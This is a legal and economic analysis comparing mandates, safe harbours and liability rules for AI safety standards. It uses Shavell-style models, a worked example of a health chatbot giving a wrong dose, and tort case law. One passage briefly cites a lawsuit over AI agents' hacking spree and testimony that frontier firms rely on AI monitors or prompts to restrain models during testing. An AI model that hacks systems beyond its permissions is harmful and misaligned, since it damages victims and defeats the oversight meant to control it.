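# Mandating AI safety standards or offering a safe harbour to firms that adopt them

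## Safety standards, liability and the ways a law can join them

An AI safety standard is a published set of practices or requirements for managing the risks of an AI system. Government bodies, standards organisations and industry groups write them, and most firms that follow one do so by choice. A legislature has two main ways to get more firms to follow one. A mandate requires firms to adopt a standard or a safety framework and penalises those that do not. A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions, such as following a standard.

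In the United States this choice has fallen mostly to the states. Congress had enacted no binding AI statute as of early 2026 (Levy and Perl, *Bounding the Black Box*, 2026). *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that lawmakers refer to the same few documents but give them quite different legal weight. Texas offers a defence to firms that follow a recognised framework. California makes developers of the most capable models disclose how they use outside standards. Colorado's original AI Act required deployers (the firms that put AI systems to use) to follow a framework and also gave them a defence for doing so. Newer bills in Illinois, Washington and elsewhere copy or combine these approaches, so following the same framework could be required in one state, a defence in another and something firms need only disclose in a third.

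### What the two leading standards contain

These laws often cite two documents. The first is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The framework is voluntary and is not specific to any industry or use. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, training and who is responsible for what. Map covers the system's purpose, its limits and the people it could harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the firm's response to the risks it has found.

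NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks each function down into short statements of what a firm should have in place. Under Map 2.2, a firm documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. Under Measure 2.3, it tests the system in conditions similar to those of real use. But *AI RMF Core* also states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and it lets firms choose among the categories according to their resources. Two firms can therefore do very different things and both truthfully report that they follow the AI RMF. That is harmless in a voluntary guide but becomes a problem once a statute attaches a penalty or a defence to following it.

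NIST's framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk a firm is ready to bear. Where no law or industry guideline supplies a limit, the firm sets a reasonable one. Measure 2.6 then calls for the firm to show that the system is safe and that its remaining risk stays within that tolerance. NIST explains that it does not set a level because acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. It lists the lack of agreed, verifiable ways to measure AI risk as a separate difficulty.

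The second document is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like those many companies already use for quality and information security. A firm that conforms to it adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on individuals and society, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls. The firm need not apply them all, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion and exclusion (ISO/IEC, 2023). It also decides what to monitor and measure. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*.

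Lawmakers may find ISO/IEC 42001 attractive because an outside body can certify a firm against it. Certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Experience with them is short, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026). A certificate is evidence that the firm has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that it is no evidence that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair".

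When a legislature names a standard in a law, it ties the law to later changes in that standard. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, according to NIST's website. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence. If a statute refers only to "the AI Risk Management Framework", courts have to work out which version a firm had to follow and whether a renamed successor counts.

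### Process standards and performance standards

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are process standards, which describe how a firm should do its work. A performance standard sets a measurable level that the product has to reach. Commercial aviation has had such standards for decades. Levy and Perl report that the limit for a function as critical as flight control is one failure in a billion hours of operation. They find no major AI framework that states an acceptable level of risk in numbers.

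Whether this is a defect depends on the kind of AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend process-based laws, which they call management-based regulation. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for a regulator to know in advance which design or test score to require. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as any other brake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) puts the analysis of medical scans in the same group, because human and machine performance can be scored against each other, and adds that most human activities have no agreed measure of this kind.

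Levy and Perl would go further by having a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate without requiring access to the model's internals. The idea is attractive, but they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, the kind of narrow tool for which Coglianese and Crum already accept performance tests. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl concede that its main statistical assumption does not hold for every kind of input. For a general-purpose chatbot that people consult about anything from tax to medicine, process standards are for now most of what a legislature can refer to. A law that rewards firms for following such standards rewards them for how they worked, regardless of how well the product turned out.

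### Who can sue, and for what

Most suits over injuries rest on negligence. The injured person (the claimant) has to prove that the firm owed her a duty to be careful, that it fell short of the level of care the law demands (the "standard of care"), and that this caused her injury. She has to show that each is more likely true than not. The standard of care differs from a published safety standard because a jury usually decides after the event what a reasonable firm would have done. A document like the AI RMF is at most one of the things the jury considers.

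Product liability law covers harm caused by defective products. Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect hurt her, but not that anyone was careless. Courts have not settled whether an AI system counts as a product. Fryc thinks product liability is the most likely fit, and claimants in the current lawsuits over chatbots are relying on it.

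Punitive damages come on top of compensation and are meant to punish. To get them, a claimant generally needs to show conduct much worse than a mistake, such as a firm knowing of a danger and carrying on.

All of these arise in private lawsuits, which the injured person brings to recover damages. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can instead bring an enforcement action against a firm that has broken a statute. The usual result is a civil penalty or a court order to change the firm's conduct, and the state can often act before anyone is hurt. A defence written for one kind of case does not automatically work in the other. Colorado's original defence, for instance, applied to actions by the attorney general. A safe harbour in an AI law may therefore block private claims, the state's claims or both.

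Records can help either side in both kinds of case. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, observes that people harmed by AI often cannot prove that an AI system was the cause, or even find out that one was involved. Audits and test results can provide the missing evidence. A firm can also use these records to help show that its process was defensible.

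### One wrong dose under six rules

Suppose a firm sells an AI health assistant directly to patients. A woman with kidney disease asks it how much of a prescribed painkiller she can take. The assistant gives her a figure that is twice the safe dose for her, and she takes that amount and is injured.

The firm has a file showing that it followed the AI RMF. The file names the executive responsible for the product, describes the intended users, lists the assistant's known limitations and includes a plan for monitoring the product and fixing errors. It also records a risk tolerance of one serious dosing error per 1,000 answers, and a test in which the assistant made 6 serious errors in 10,000 dosing questions. That is 0.6 errors per 1,000, which is within the firm's tolerance, so the assistant passes. If patients ask a million dosing questions a month, the same rate produces about 600 serious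 errors. The numbers are made up, but the AI RMF contains no figure that would rule them out.

What the file is worth depends on which of six legal effects the standard has.

**Admissible evidence.** This is the usual position when no statute deals with the matter. The patient has to prove every part of her negligence claim, so she loses if the jury finds the evidence on carelessness evenly balanced. The firm has to prove nothing, but it will show the jury its file as a sign of reasonable care. If the 10,000 test questions included hardly any from people with kidney disease, the patient can use the same file to show that the firm did not test in conditions like those of real use.

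In a strict liability claim the firm's care is irrelevant, so the file matters only for whether the design was defective or the warning inadequate. Fryc reports that most states, but not all, consider industry standards on those questions. He also suggests that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases involving AI. That seems too strong, since the passage he quotes shows only that many states let a party present such standards as evidence. The file tends to help the firm on punitive damages by showing good faith, unless it also shows that the firm knew about the danger to kidney patients and failed to warn them.

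Under a **rebuttable presumption**, if the firm proves that it followed the AI RMF, the court must conclude that it took reasonable care unless the patient proves otherwise. In a negligence suit this helps the firm less than it seems to, because the patient already had to prove carelessness. It hurts her most if she was hoping that the jury would infer carelessness from the wrong dose alone, or if the statute demands unusually strong proof to overcome the presumption. She could still win by pointing to the gap in the test questions. A presumption helps a firm more when the firm would otherwise have to prove its own compliance with a statute. The Washington bill that Fryc describes works this way, presuming that a firm that follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 meets the bill's own requirements. The EU has a comparable rule for officially recognised "harmonised" standards, but ISO/IEC 42001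 is not one of them.

Under an **affirmative defence**, the patient can prove her whole case, including carelessness, and still lose. The firm has to prove that it met the conditions of the defence, which fails if the evidence on that is evenly balanced. The argument in court therefore shifts from the dose to the firm's records, and whether they show compliance with a framework that is not a checklist and lets its users choose among the categories. The firm will say that it complied, and her lawyer will say that testing without kidney patients is not what Measure 2.3 describes. A legislature can narrow this argument by writing the conditions into the statute. According to Fryc, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont do some of this by requiring a developer that wants protection from product liability suits to test and audit its system and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering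 the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing.

An **immunity** bars a type of claim against firms that qualify. The firm has to prove that it qualifies, but if it need only hold a current certificate, a judge may be able to dismiss the suit before the patient has seen any internal documents. She can argue only that the firm does not qualify or that the immunity does not cover her claim. The test questions might never be examined. The AI RMF would be an awkward basis for an immunity because NIST does not certify firms against it. A judge could check an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate much more easily, but the immunity would then rest on a document that does not show whether this assistant gives safe doses.

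**A duty to disclose.** The law requires the firm to publish whether and how it follows a standard. In an enforcement action, the attorney general has to prove that the statement is missing or false, and the firm can use the file to show that it is true. The patient's lawsuit is as hard to win as it was under the first rule, except that she can now compare the firm's public statement with what it did. A pure disclosure law does not require good practice, so a firm that announced it followed no standard would comply.

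**A duty to follow** the standard is the mandate proper. The attorney general has to prove that the firm did not follow the standard, but not that a patient was injured. If the firm's file shows that it complied, the state has no case, even though a woman has been hurt. Depending on how the legislature wrote the law, it might let her sue over a breach of the mandate, reserve enforcement to the state, or leave ordinary lawsuits as they were. If it leaves them alone, the file is again one piece of evidence for the jury, and the firm can comply fully with the mandate and still owe her damages.

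### Combining a mandate with a safe harbour

A legislature can choose more than one of these effects. Colorado's original act combined a duty to follow a framework with an affirmative defence, and the Washington bill includes both a presumption of conformity and a rebuttable presumption for deployers. A state could also require a standard without changing the rules for lawsuits or offering firms any protection.

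The combinations differ most when the standard is too weak, as it arguably is in the example, where a firm could set its own tolerance at a level that injures hundreds of people a month. If the state requires the standard but still allows lawsuits, a jury can find that a reasonable firm would have done more, and the firm then pays for the injury. If following the standard is a complete defence, the patient bears the loss. A legislature that offers a complete defence therefore relies heavily on the quality of the standard it names. Some commenters told NTIA they doubted that AI firms should have a safe harbour for harms their systems cause. One group, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit mainly to escape liability.

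## What economic theory predicts for each design

Economists have compared lawsuits with safety rules for decades. Under liability, a firm pays for harm after it happens, while under regulation the state sets a level of care beforehand. A mandate is a form of regulation. A safe harbour reduces the pressure of lawsuits to get more firms to follow a standard, so its value depends on how well lawsuits were already working.

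### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

A firm that understands its own product can match its care to the danger. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. This argument favours liability, and it probably applies to the companies that train the largest models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes those companies' safety practices as often highly opaque to outsiders. The argument is much weaker for a clinic that buys a chatbot, since the clinic may know less than a regulator about how such systems fail.

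Ability to pay matters because a firm that owns $10m loses no more from a $100m accident than from a $10m one. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) gives this as one of three main reasons why frontier AI firms spend too little on safety. It proposes making those firms jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay.

Lawsuits also fail to deter if the harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread thinly over many people. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supports strict liability by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few developers' labs. The same problem weakens safe harbours, because a firm that expects no successful suits has little reason to earn protection from them.

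Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator also has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone.

### Using both together

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses the first three factors mathematically, leaving out running costs. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. Society does best when the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a firm with assets *y*, which faces a suit with probability *q*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* × min(*h*, *y*) is what it expects to pay after an accident. So if an accident would do $100m of harm, a firm with $100m in assets that victims sue successfully 30% of the time takes as much care as a firm with $30m that they always sue successfully.

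Shavell then considers firms that must meet a standard and also remain liable. Each firm takes the level of care the standard requires or the level the threat of a lawsuit would make it choose, whichever is higher. The most dangerous firms tend to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability.

In Shavell's numerical example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard, used alone, requires $86.12 of care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone does better than that standard. Combining liability with a $70 standard does best, and the standard then affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If firms instead have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to make any firm take more care than the standard requires,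 so the best standard is again $86.12 and keeping liability adds nothing.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a different problem, uncertainty. They concluded that negligence law alone leads to inefficient care under uncertainty, that a safety standard can correct this, and that the standard should again be lower than it would need to be if used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needs one more assumption, which is mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that combining liability and regulation can also be best where damages only partly compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury.

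The theory recommends a modest standard because lawsuits will push the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If a legislature creates a safe harbour by making compliance with such a minimum a complete defence, lawsuits no longer push those firms to do more. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, meeting regulatory requirements does not make a firm immune from liability, and that people tend to regard those requirements as minimal.

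### Three firms under three rules

Suppose an AI product could cause one accident, with harm of $100m. If the firm takes no care, the chance of the accident is 10%, so the expected cost is $10m. Following the published standard costs $2m and cuts the chance to 5%, for a total expected cost of $7m. Extra care, which includes everything in the standard, costs $5m and cuts the chance to 1%, for a total of $6m, so it is best for society.

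Three firms with assets of $100m, $30m and $10m sell such a product, and each can lose at most its assets. Victims always sue and win unless the firm has a defence, and each firm picks the option that costs it least on average. The table shows the cost of care plus the damages the firm expects to pay, in millions of dollars. The last column instead shows the cost of care plus the total expected harm, whoever bears it.

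| Rule | Assets | No care | Standard | Extra care | Firm chooses | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 100 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Extra care | 6 |
| Liability alone | 30 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 5 + 0.3 = 5.3 | No care | 10 |
| Liability alone | 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 | No care | 10 |
| Full safe harbour | 100 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Standard | 7 |
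| Full safe harbour | 30 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Standard | 7 |
| Full safe harbour | 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 | No care | 10 |
| Enforced mandate, liability kept | 100 | 10 + fine | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Extra care | 6 |
| Enforced mandate, liability kept | 30 | 3 + fine | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 5 + 0.3 = 5.3 | Standard | 7 |
| Enforced mandate, liability kept | 10 | 1 + fine | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 | Standard | 7 |

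The total across the three firms is $26m under liability alone, $24m under the safe harbour and $20m under the mandate, excluding enforcement costs.

The safe harbour makes the $100m firm less safe. The firm gains nothing in court from the additional $3m of care, however much good that care would do, so it drops to the standard. The chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5%, and victims who would have been fully compensated now get nothing. This is the main economic objection to a full safe harbour.

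For the $30m firm the result is reversed. Under liability alone it does not comply, because following the standard costs $2m and saves only $1.5m in expected damages. Under the safe harbour it does comply, because the same $2m removes all $3m of its expected damages. Even its victims do better on average. Their expected loss falls from $7m (a 10% chance of losing the $70m that the firm cannot pay) to $5m (a 5% chance of losing the full $100m).

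The overall effect of a safe harbour depends on the mix of firms. With these numbers, it raises the care taken by firms with assets between $20m and $40m, lowers that of firms with more than $75m, and leaves the rest unchanged. Each $100m firm that reduces its care adds $1m to the total cost, and each $30m firm that adopts the standard saves $3m. A safe harbour therefore does better than liability alone if there are fewer than three $100m firms for each $30m firm.

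Weak lawsuits change the result for large firms too. If victims of the $100m firm win only half the time, it expects to pay $5m with no care, $4.5m with the standard and $5.5m with extra care. It would therefore do only what the standard requires, and a safe harbour would not reduce its care. If AI firms already escape most lawsuits, a safe harbour is less likely to discourage care beyond the standard, but it also gives firms less incentive to adopt the standard.

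Reputation can also keep a protected firm careful. Under the safe harbour, the $100m firm would still choose extra care if an accident would cost it more than $75m in lost business. It would lose that business only if customers learned of the accident and blamed the firm, which is more likely after a widely reported disaster than after thousands of small errors.

### What it takes to enforce the mandate

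The mandate's advantage depends on enforcement. The $30m firm saves $0.5m by ignoring the standard and the $10m firm saves $1.5m, so each complies only if it expects to pay more than that in fines. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $5m for the $30m firm and $15m for the $10m firm, which cannot pay that much.

Even a fine that takes everything the $10m firm owns deters it only if the regulator catches more than about one violation in six. If the regulator catches a violation with probability *d*, the firm's expected loss from violating the standard, in millions of dollars, is 10*d* + (1 − *d*), because a firm that is not caught still has a 10% chance of losing $10m to its victims. This exceeds the $2.5m cost of complying once *d* passes one-sixth. A lack of assets therefore weakens fines as well as liability. Shavell's model avoids this problem by assuming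 that a firm must meet the standard before it can operate, which corresponds to a licence or a power to block release. A legislature that wants to reach very small firms probably needs a similar requirement.

Before enforcement costs, the mandate saves $4m compared with the safe harbour, so inspections are worthwhile if they cost less than about $1.3m per firm. A safe harbour is cheaper to run until someone sues, but the parties may then spend heavily arguing about whether the firm complied.

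A legislature could also require the standard and make compliance a complete defence. All three firms would then choose the standard, for a total of $21m. That is only $1m worse than the mandate with liability, because liability leads only the $100m firm to take more care than the standard requires.

### When the standard is too low or out of date

So far, the standard has halved the risk for $2m. Suppose instead that the standard-setters asked for too little, so that following the standard costs $0.5m and leaves a 9% chance of harm. Or suppose the standard was sound when they wrote it, but attackers have since learned to get around the tests it lists, so that it still costs $2m but now leaves a 9% chance. Extra care still costs $5m and leaves a 1% chance. The table gives the total expected cost for the three firms.

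| Standard | Liability alone | Full safe harbour | Enforced mandate, liability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: $2m, 5% chance | $26m | $24m | $20m |
| Too low: $0.5m, 9% chance | $26m | $28.5m | $25m |
| Out of date: $2m, 9% chance | $26m | $32m | $28m |

Under the safe harbour, all three firms adopt the low standard, including the $10m firm that ignored the sound standard, because $0.5m is a cheap way to remove even a small exposure to liability. But the $100m firm now stops reducing its risk at 9%, and the total is higher than if the legislature had done nothing. High take-up is therefore poor evidence that a safe harbour is working.

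With the out-of-date standard, both designs do worse than liability alone. The mandate makes the $30m and $10m firms each spend $2m to prevent $1m of expected harm. The safe harbour leads the $100m firm to spend $2m just as wastefully and to give up the care that worked. If liability remains, a firm that discovers the new attack has a reason to respond before the standard changes. Out-of-date standards are a serious problem for AI, where methods of attack and testing change faster than most standards bodies can revise a document.

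A weak mandate can also lower safety by changing how firms rely on each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a low minimum for the specialist only, the developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. In one simulation with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three final products less safe than they were with no rule. Adding a minimum for the developer avoided this. The model treats safety as a single number that everyone can observe, which makes regulating easier than it is in practice, but the warning about regulating only specialists seems sound.

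### Uncertainty, small firms and partial protection

The example assumes that firms can predict their liability, which supporters of safe harbours dispute. A firm that cannot tell what a jury will call reasonable may do too much or too little. Suppose the $100m firm follows the original standard and expects a jury to find it careless half the time. Its cost is $2m plus half of $5m, or $4.5m. If another $1m of paperwork made no one safer but cut the chance of an adverse verdict to 10%, the firm's cost would fall to $3.5m, so it would pay for the paperwork. Now suppose juries are poor at spotting carelessness, and find against a firm 30% of the time if it took no care and 25% of the time if it followed the standard. Taking no care costs $3m and following the standard costs $3.25m, so the firm does nothing. In both cases, a clear safe harbour would lead the firm to do exactly what the standard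 requires.

Uncertainty can also stop firms from offering a useful product. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) provides the best formal argument for a safe harbour on these grounds. In its model, some firms are risky and should take precautions, others are safe and need not, and courts sometimes confuse the two. Suppose a risky firm can cut its accident risk from 10% to 1% by spending $5m, a safe firm's risk is 2% whatever it does, and courts mistake one kind for the other 20% of the time. Damages of $62.5m are just enough to make the risky firm take care, since 10% × 80% × $62.5m = $5m. The safe firm then expects to pay 2% × 20% × $62.5m = $0.25m. It will abandon a product that would earn it less than that, even if the product is worth many times more to the public.

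A regulator that sorts firms in advance can reduce this loss by protecting the ones it finds safe from damages. Full protection is best if the product benefits society even when a risky firm takes no precautions. If it doesn't, and the regulator sometimes makes mistakes, firms it finds safe should still face reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full protection might suit some drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or aircraft.

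Their argument supports AI safe harbours less than it first appears to. It depends on an official classifying each firm with some accuracy, but no official does this when a firm chooses its own risk tolerance and keeps its own file. It also leaves out firms that cannot pay. Full protection requires a product's benefits to exceed the expected harm from a careless developer, which is a hard condition to meet for a model that could cause a catastrophe. A useful product with limited dangers, such as software that summarises meetings, meets it much more easily.

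A separate objection to mandates is that they can drive small firms out of the market. The $10m firm has to spend a fifth of its assets on the standard. If it can earn only $2m from the product, a mandate that costs it $2.5m in total will make it leave. Society loses from its exit only if the product is worth more than $7m, the total expected cost of supplying it under the standard. The objection is stronger if a small firm also has few users and could do at most $10m of harm. The total expected cost is then $1m with no care and $2.5m with the standard, so the mandate wastes $1.5m. An exemption for small firms therefore makes sense if they pose small risks, but much less sense if they can release systems that do as much damage as a large firm's.

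The usual compromise is a partial defence, which reduces a complying firm's liability without ending it. The example suggests that a simple discount on damages is hard to get right, because no single figure works for both firms. Firms that comply must still owe at least $75m after an accident to keep the $100m firm taking extra care, but no more than $20m to persuade the $30m firm to comply.

A rebuttable presumption can do somewhat better than a flat discount, because a jury can distinguish a firm that stopped at the standard from one that went further. Suppose victims never overcome the presumption against a firm that took extra care, but do so 65% of the time against one that merely complied. The $100m firm then expects to pay $5.25m if it only meets the standard and $5m if it takes extra care, so it takes extra care. The $30m firm expects to pay just under $3m if it meets the standard,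 slightly less than if it does nothing. This result requires victims to overcome the presumption against merely compliant firms between 60% and 67% of the time, a range too narrow for any legislature to target. Still, a defence that fails when a firm ignored an obvious further precaution preserves more of the incentive to take extra care than a flat discount does. Another option is to limit the types of claim the safe harbour covers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect certified developers only when their customers misuse a model.

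### Recent models of AI liability

Economists have begun to model AI specifically, and several of these models suggest that the right rule depends on the kind of harm. Chen and Hua, writing in *The Economic Journal*, separate ordinary losses from extreme risks so large that full liability is impractical. For ordinary losses, making AI firms pay more than the actual harm can raise welfare, because it discourages them from giving systems too much autonomy. For research aimed at reducing extreme risk, liability cannot achieve full efficiency, and rules that limit the risk directly can do better. This is Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay, and it favours mandates for catastrophic risks in particular.

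Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, shows that partial liability is sometimes best. In the model, a developer can give some users access before attackers get it. In the leading case, full liability is optimal if this head start is long enough. But if delaying wider access has significant drawbacks, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better.

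Insurance can cover harm that a firm could not pay for itself, and insurers can encourage care by charging careless clients more, but the $30m firm would not buy full cover voluntarily. It would pay $5m for extra care and $1m for a fair premium, compared with an expected loss of $3m if it stayed uninsured and took no extra care. A law could make cover compulsory, although the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, doubts that insurers can model the most serious AI risks or get their clients to reduce them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the more effective insurers are at reducing a kind of harm, the stronger the case for making developers liable for it.

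It also matters which firm in the supply chain is liable. In one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the upstream model provider liable leaves safety investment and profits unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on through higher access fees. De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making operators liable is desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology changes. A safe harbour for a firm that could not have prevented the harm changes who pays for it but has little effect on safety.

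*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) contains the most relevant model for documented commitments. Chan finds conditions under which the best liability rule, given the record a court will see, is no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour or something else. But the AI developer can design that record along with the product, which Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design". A safe harbour that depends on documents gives firms a stronger incentive to design good documents, which may be cheaper than designing a safer system.

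### Predictions that evidence can test

The theory gives fairly specific predictions, and some of them would embarrass one side or the other if they failed.

- A full safe harbour should attract firms that have something to lose but were not already complying. If most of the firms that claim it met the standard before the law passed, the state has given up liability for very little.
- Firms that were doing more than the standard should cut back once they have full protection, and should cut back less under a partial defence. If they do not, reputation or something else is keeping them careful, and the main objection to safe harbours is weaker than it looks.
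- Where successful suits are rare, a safe harbour should change little. In the example, the $100m firm adopts the standard to gain protection only if victims would otherwise win more than 20% of the time.
- A mandate should raise compliance where the expected penalty exceeds what the firm saves by ignoring the rule, and should do little where nobody inspects.
- Harm among protected firms should grow as a standard ages, and should fall after a substantial revision.
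- Protection that depends on records should increase the amount of documentation more reliably than it reduces accidents. A study that counts policies and certificates would then overstate the benefit, so researchers need to measure harm directly, or at least how systems perform in tests that the firms did not design.

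## How courts treat a documented standard when no statute decides

Mandates and safe harbours both change a body of law that American judges developed mostly in cases about boats, machinery and cars. Courts applying that law already give published safety standards some weight, so a firm can judge the value of a safe harbour only by comparing it with the protection it has now.

### Industry custom and reasonable care

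In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) recounts that the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers. With working receivers, the crews would have heard a forecast of strong winds and could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did.

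Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radio receivers, but the appeals court held the tugs liable anyway. In a famous passage, which Whitney reprints in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand accepts that common practice is usually reasonable. But he says "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts have the final say on what care requires. A receiver cost little, was fairly reliable and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

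Kierans and colleagues rely on this case to argue that the AI RMF could carry legal weight without a mandate. They describe going without a radio as common practice, but Hand found no custom at all, since some tugs had sets and some did not. He wrote that where some firms have thought a precaution necessary, a court can at least say that they were right. This narrower point may matter more for AI, because developers differ a lot in what they do before a release. A claimant can begin to build a good case by showing that a few competitors took a cheap precaution that the defendant skipped.

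The broader rule matters when the whole industry does the same thing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and similar groups testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on prompts to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If a jury thinks these safeguards are inadequate, a firm gains little by proving that its rivals use them too.

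Courts usually give a published standard more weight than unwritten custom because experts have thought about it. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court that called industry standards "often highly probative" of the standard of care, and a federal court in Florida that admitted advisory guidelines as relevant but "not conclusive". In the South Carolina case, *Elledge*, the family of an injured child wanted to use playground guidelines against a school district. A plaintiff could likewise use the AI RMF against a firm that never adopted it.

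### Obeying a safety statute and breaking one

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in Restatements that many courts follow. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence that the defendant was careful, but the jury can still find negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. The Restatement on products liability applies a similar rule to defective designs and warnings, and extends it to regulations. Bowman and Brooke, a law firm, describes compliance with government and industry standards as "never an absolute defense" for manufacturers. Exceptions include cases where a federal rule overrides state claims altogether.

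Breaking a safety statute has a much stronger effect. Under the Restatement, a defendant who does so without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused her injury, and in some states the breach only creates a presumption of negligence or counts as evidence of it.

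A mandate can therefore change lawsuits even if it does not mention them. Take the AI health assistant that gave a woman with kidney disease twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Suppose the state requires firms to test such products on every major patient group, and this firm left out kidney patients. She would have to prove that the firm left them out and that the missing test would have prevented her injury, but she would no longer have to persuade a jury that a reasonable firm would have tested on people like her. Such a mandate exposes firms that ignore it to liability without giving much protection to firms that comply.

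The effect depends heavily on how the duty is drafted. A duty to test dosing answers for kidney patients is specific enough for a judge to say whether the firm broke it. A duty to "follow the AI RMF" is much looser, and a judge might well refuse to treat it as a rule of conduct. Breach of a disclosure law is also a poor basis for a claim over a wrong dose. A firm that fails to publish its safety framework has broken the law, but a publication duty is arguably not meant to prevent that type of accident. A legislature can also expressly bar claimants from using a breach in private suits.

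### Strict liability and the Pennsylvania rule

Evidence that a firm complied with a standard helps it less when the claim is that its product was defective, because the firm's care is not the issue. In two states, the jury may never see that evidence. The best-known recent example is *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Justice Mundy, 2023). Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. He argued that the design was defective because a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer's expert had concluded in a report that the scaffold met federal workplace safety rules and American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standards.

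The trial judge kept all of this from the jury. When jurors asked to inspect scaffolds, the manufacturer's lawyers covered the certification stickers. The jurors also asked whether the federal workplace regulator inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them to ignore the regulator. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5m.

On appeal, the manufacturer argued that jurors had to weigh the product's dangers against the cost of making it safer. This is a question about reasonable conduct, and compliance with a standard bears on it. Three justices of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed because, as DLA Piper (2024) explains, the court had never overruled an earlier decision that excluded such evidence. The intermediate appeals court had explained more fully that a product can be unsafe even if its maker took "all possible care". In an older Pennsylvania case, the court also reasoned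 that a whole industry can share the same bad design, much as Hand said of the tugs.

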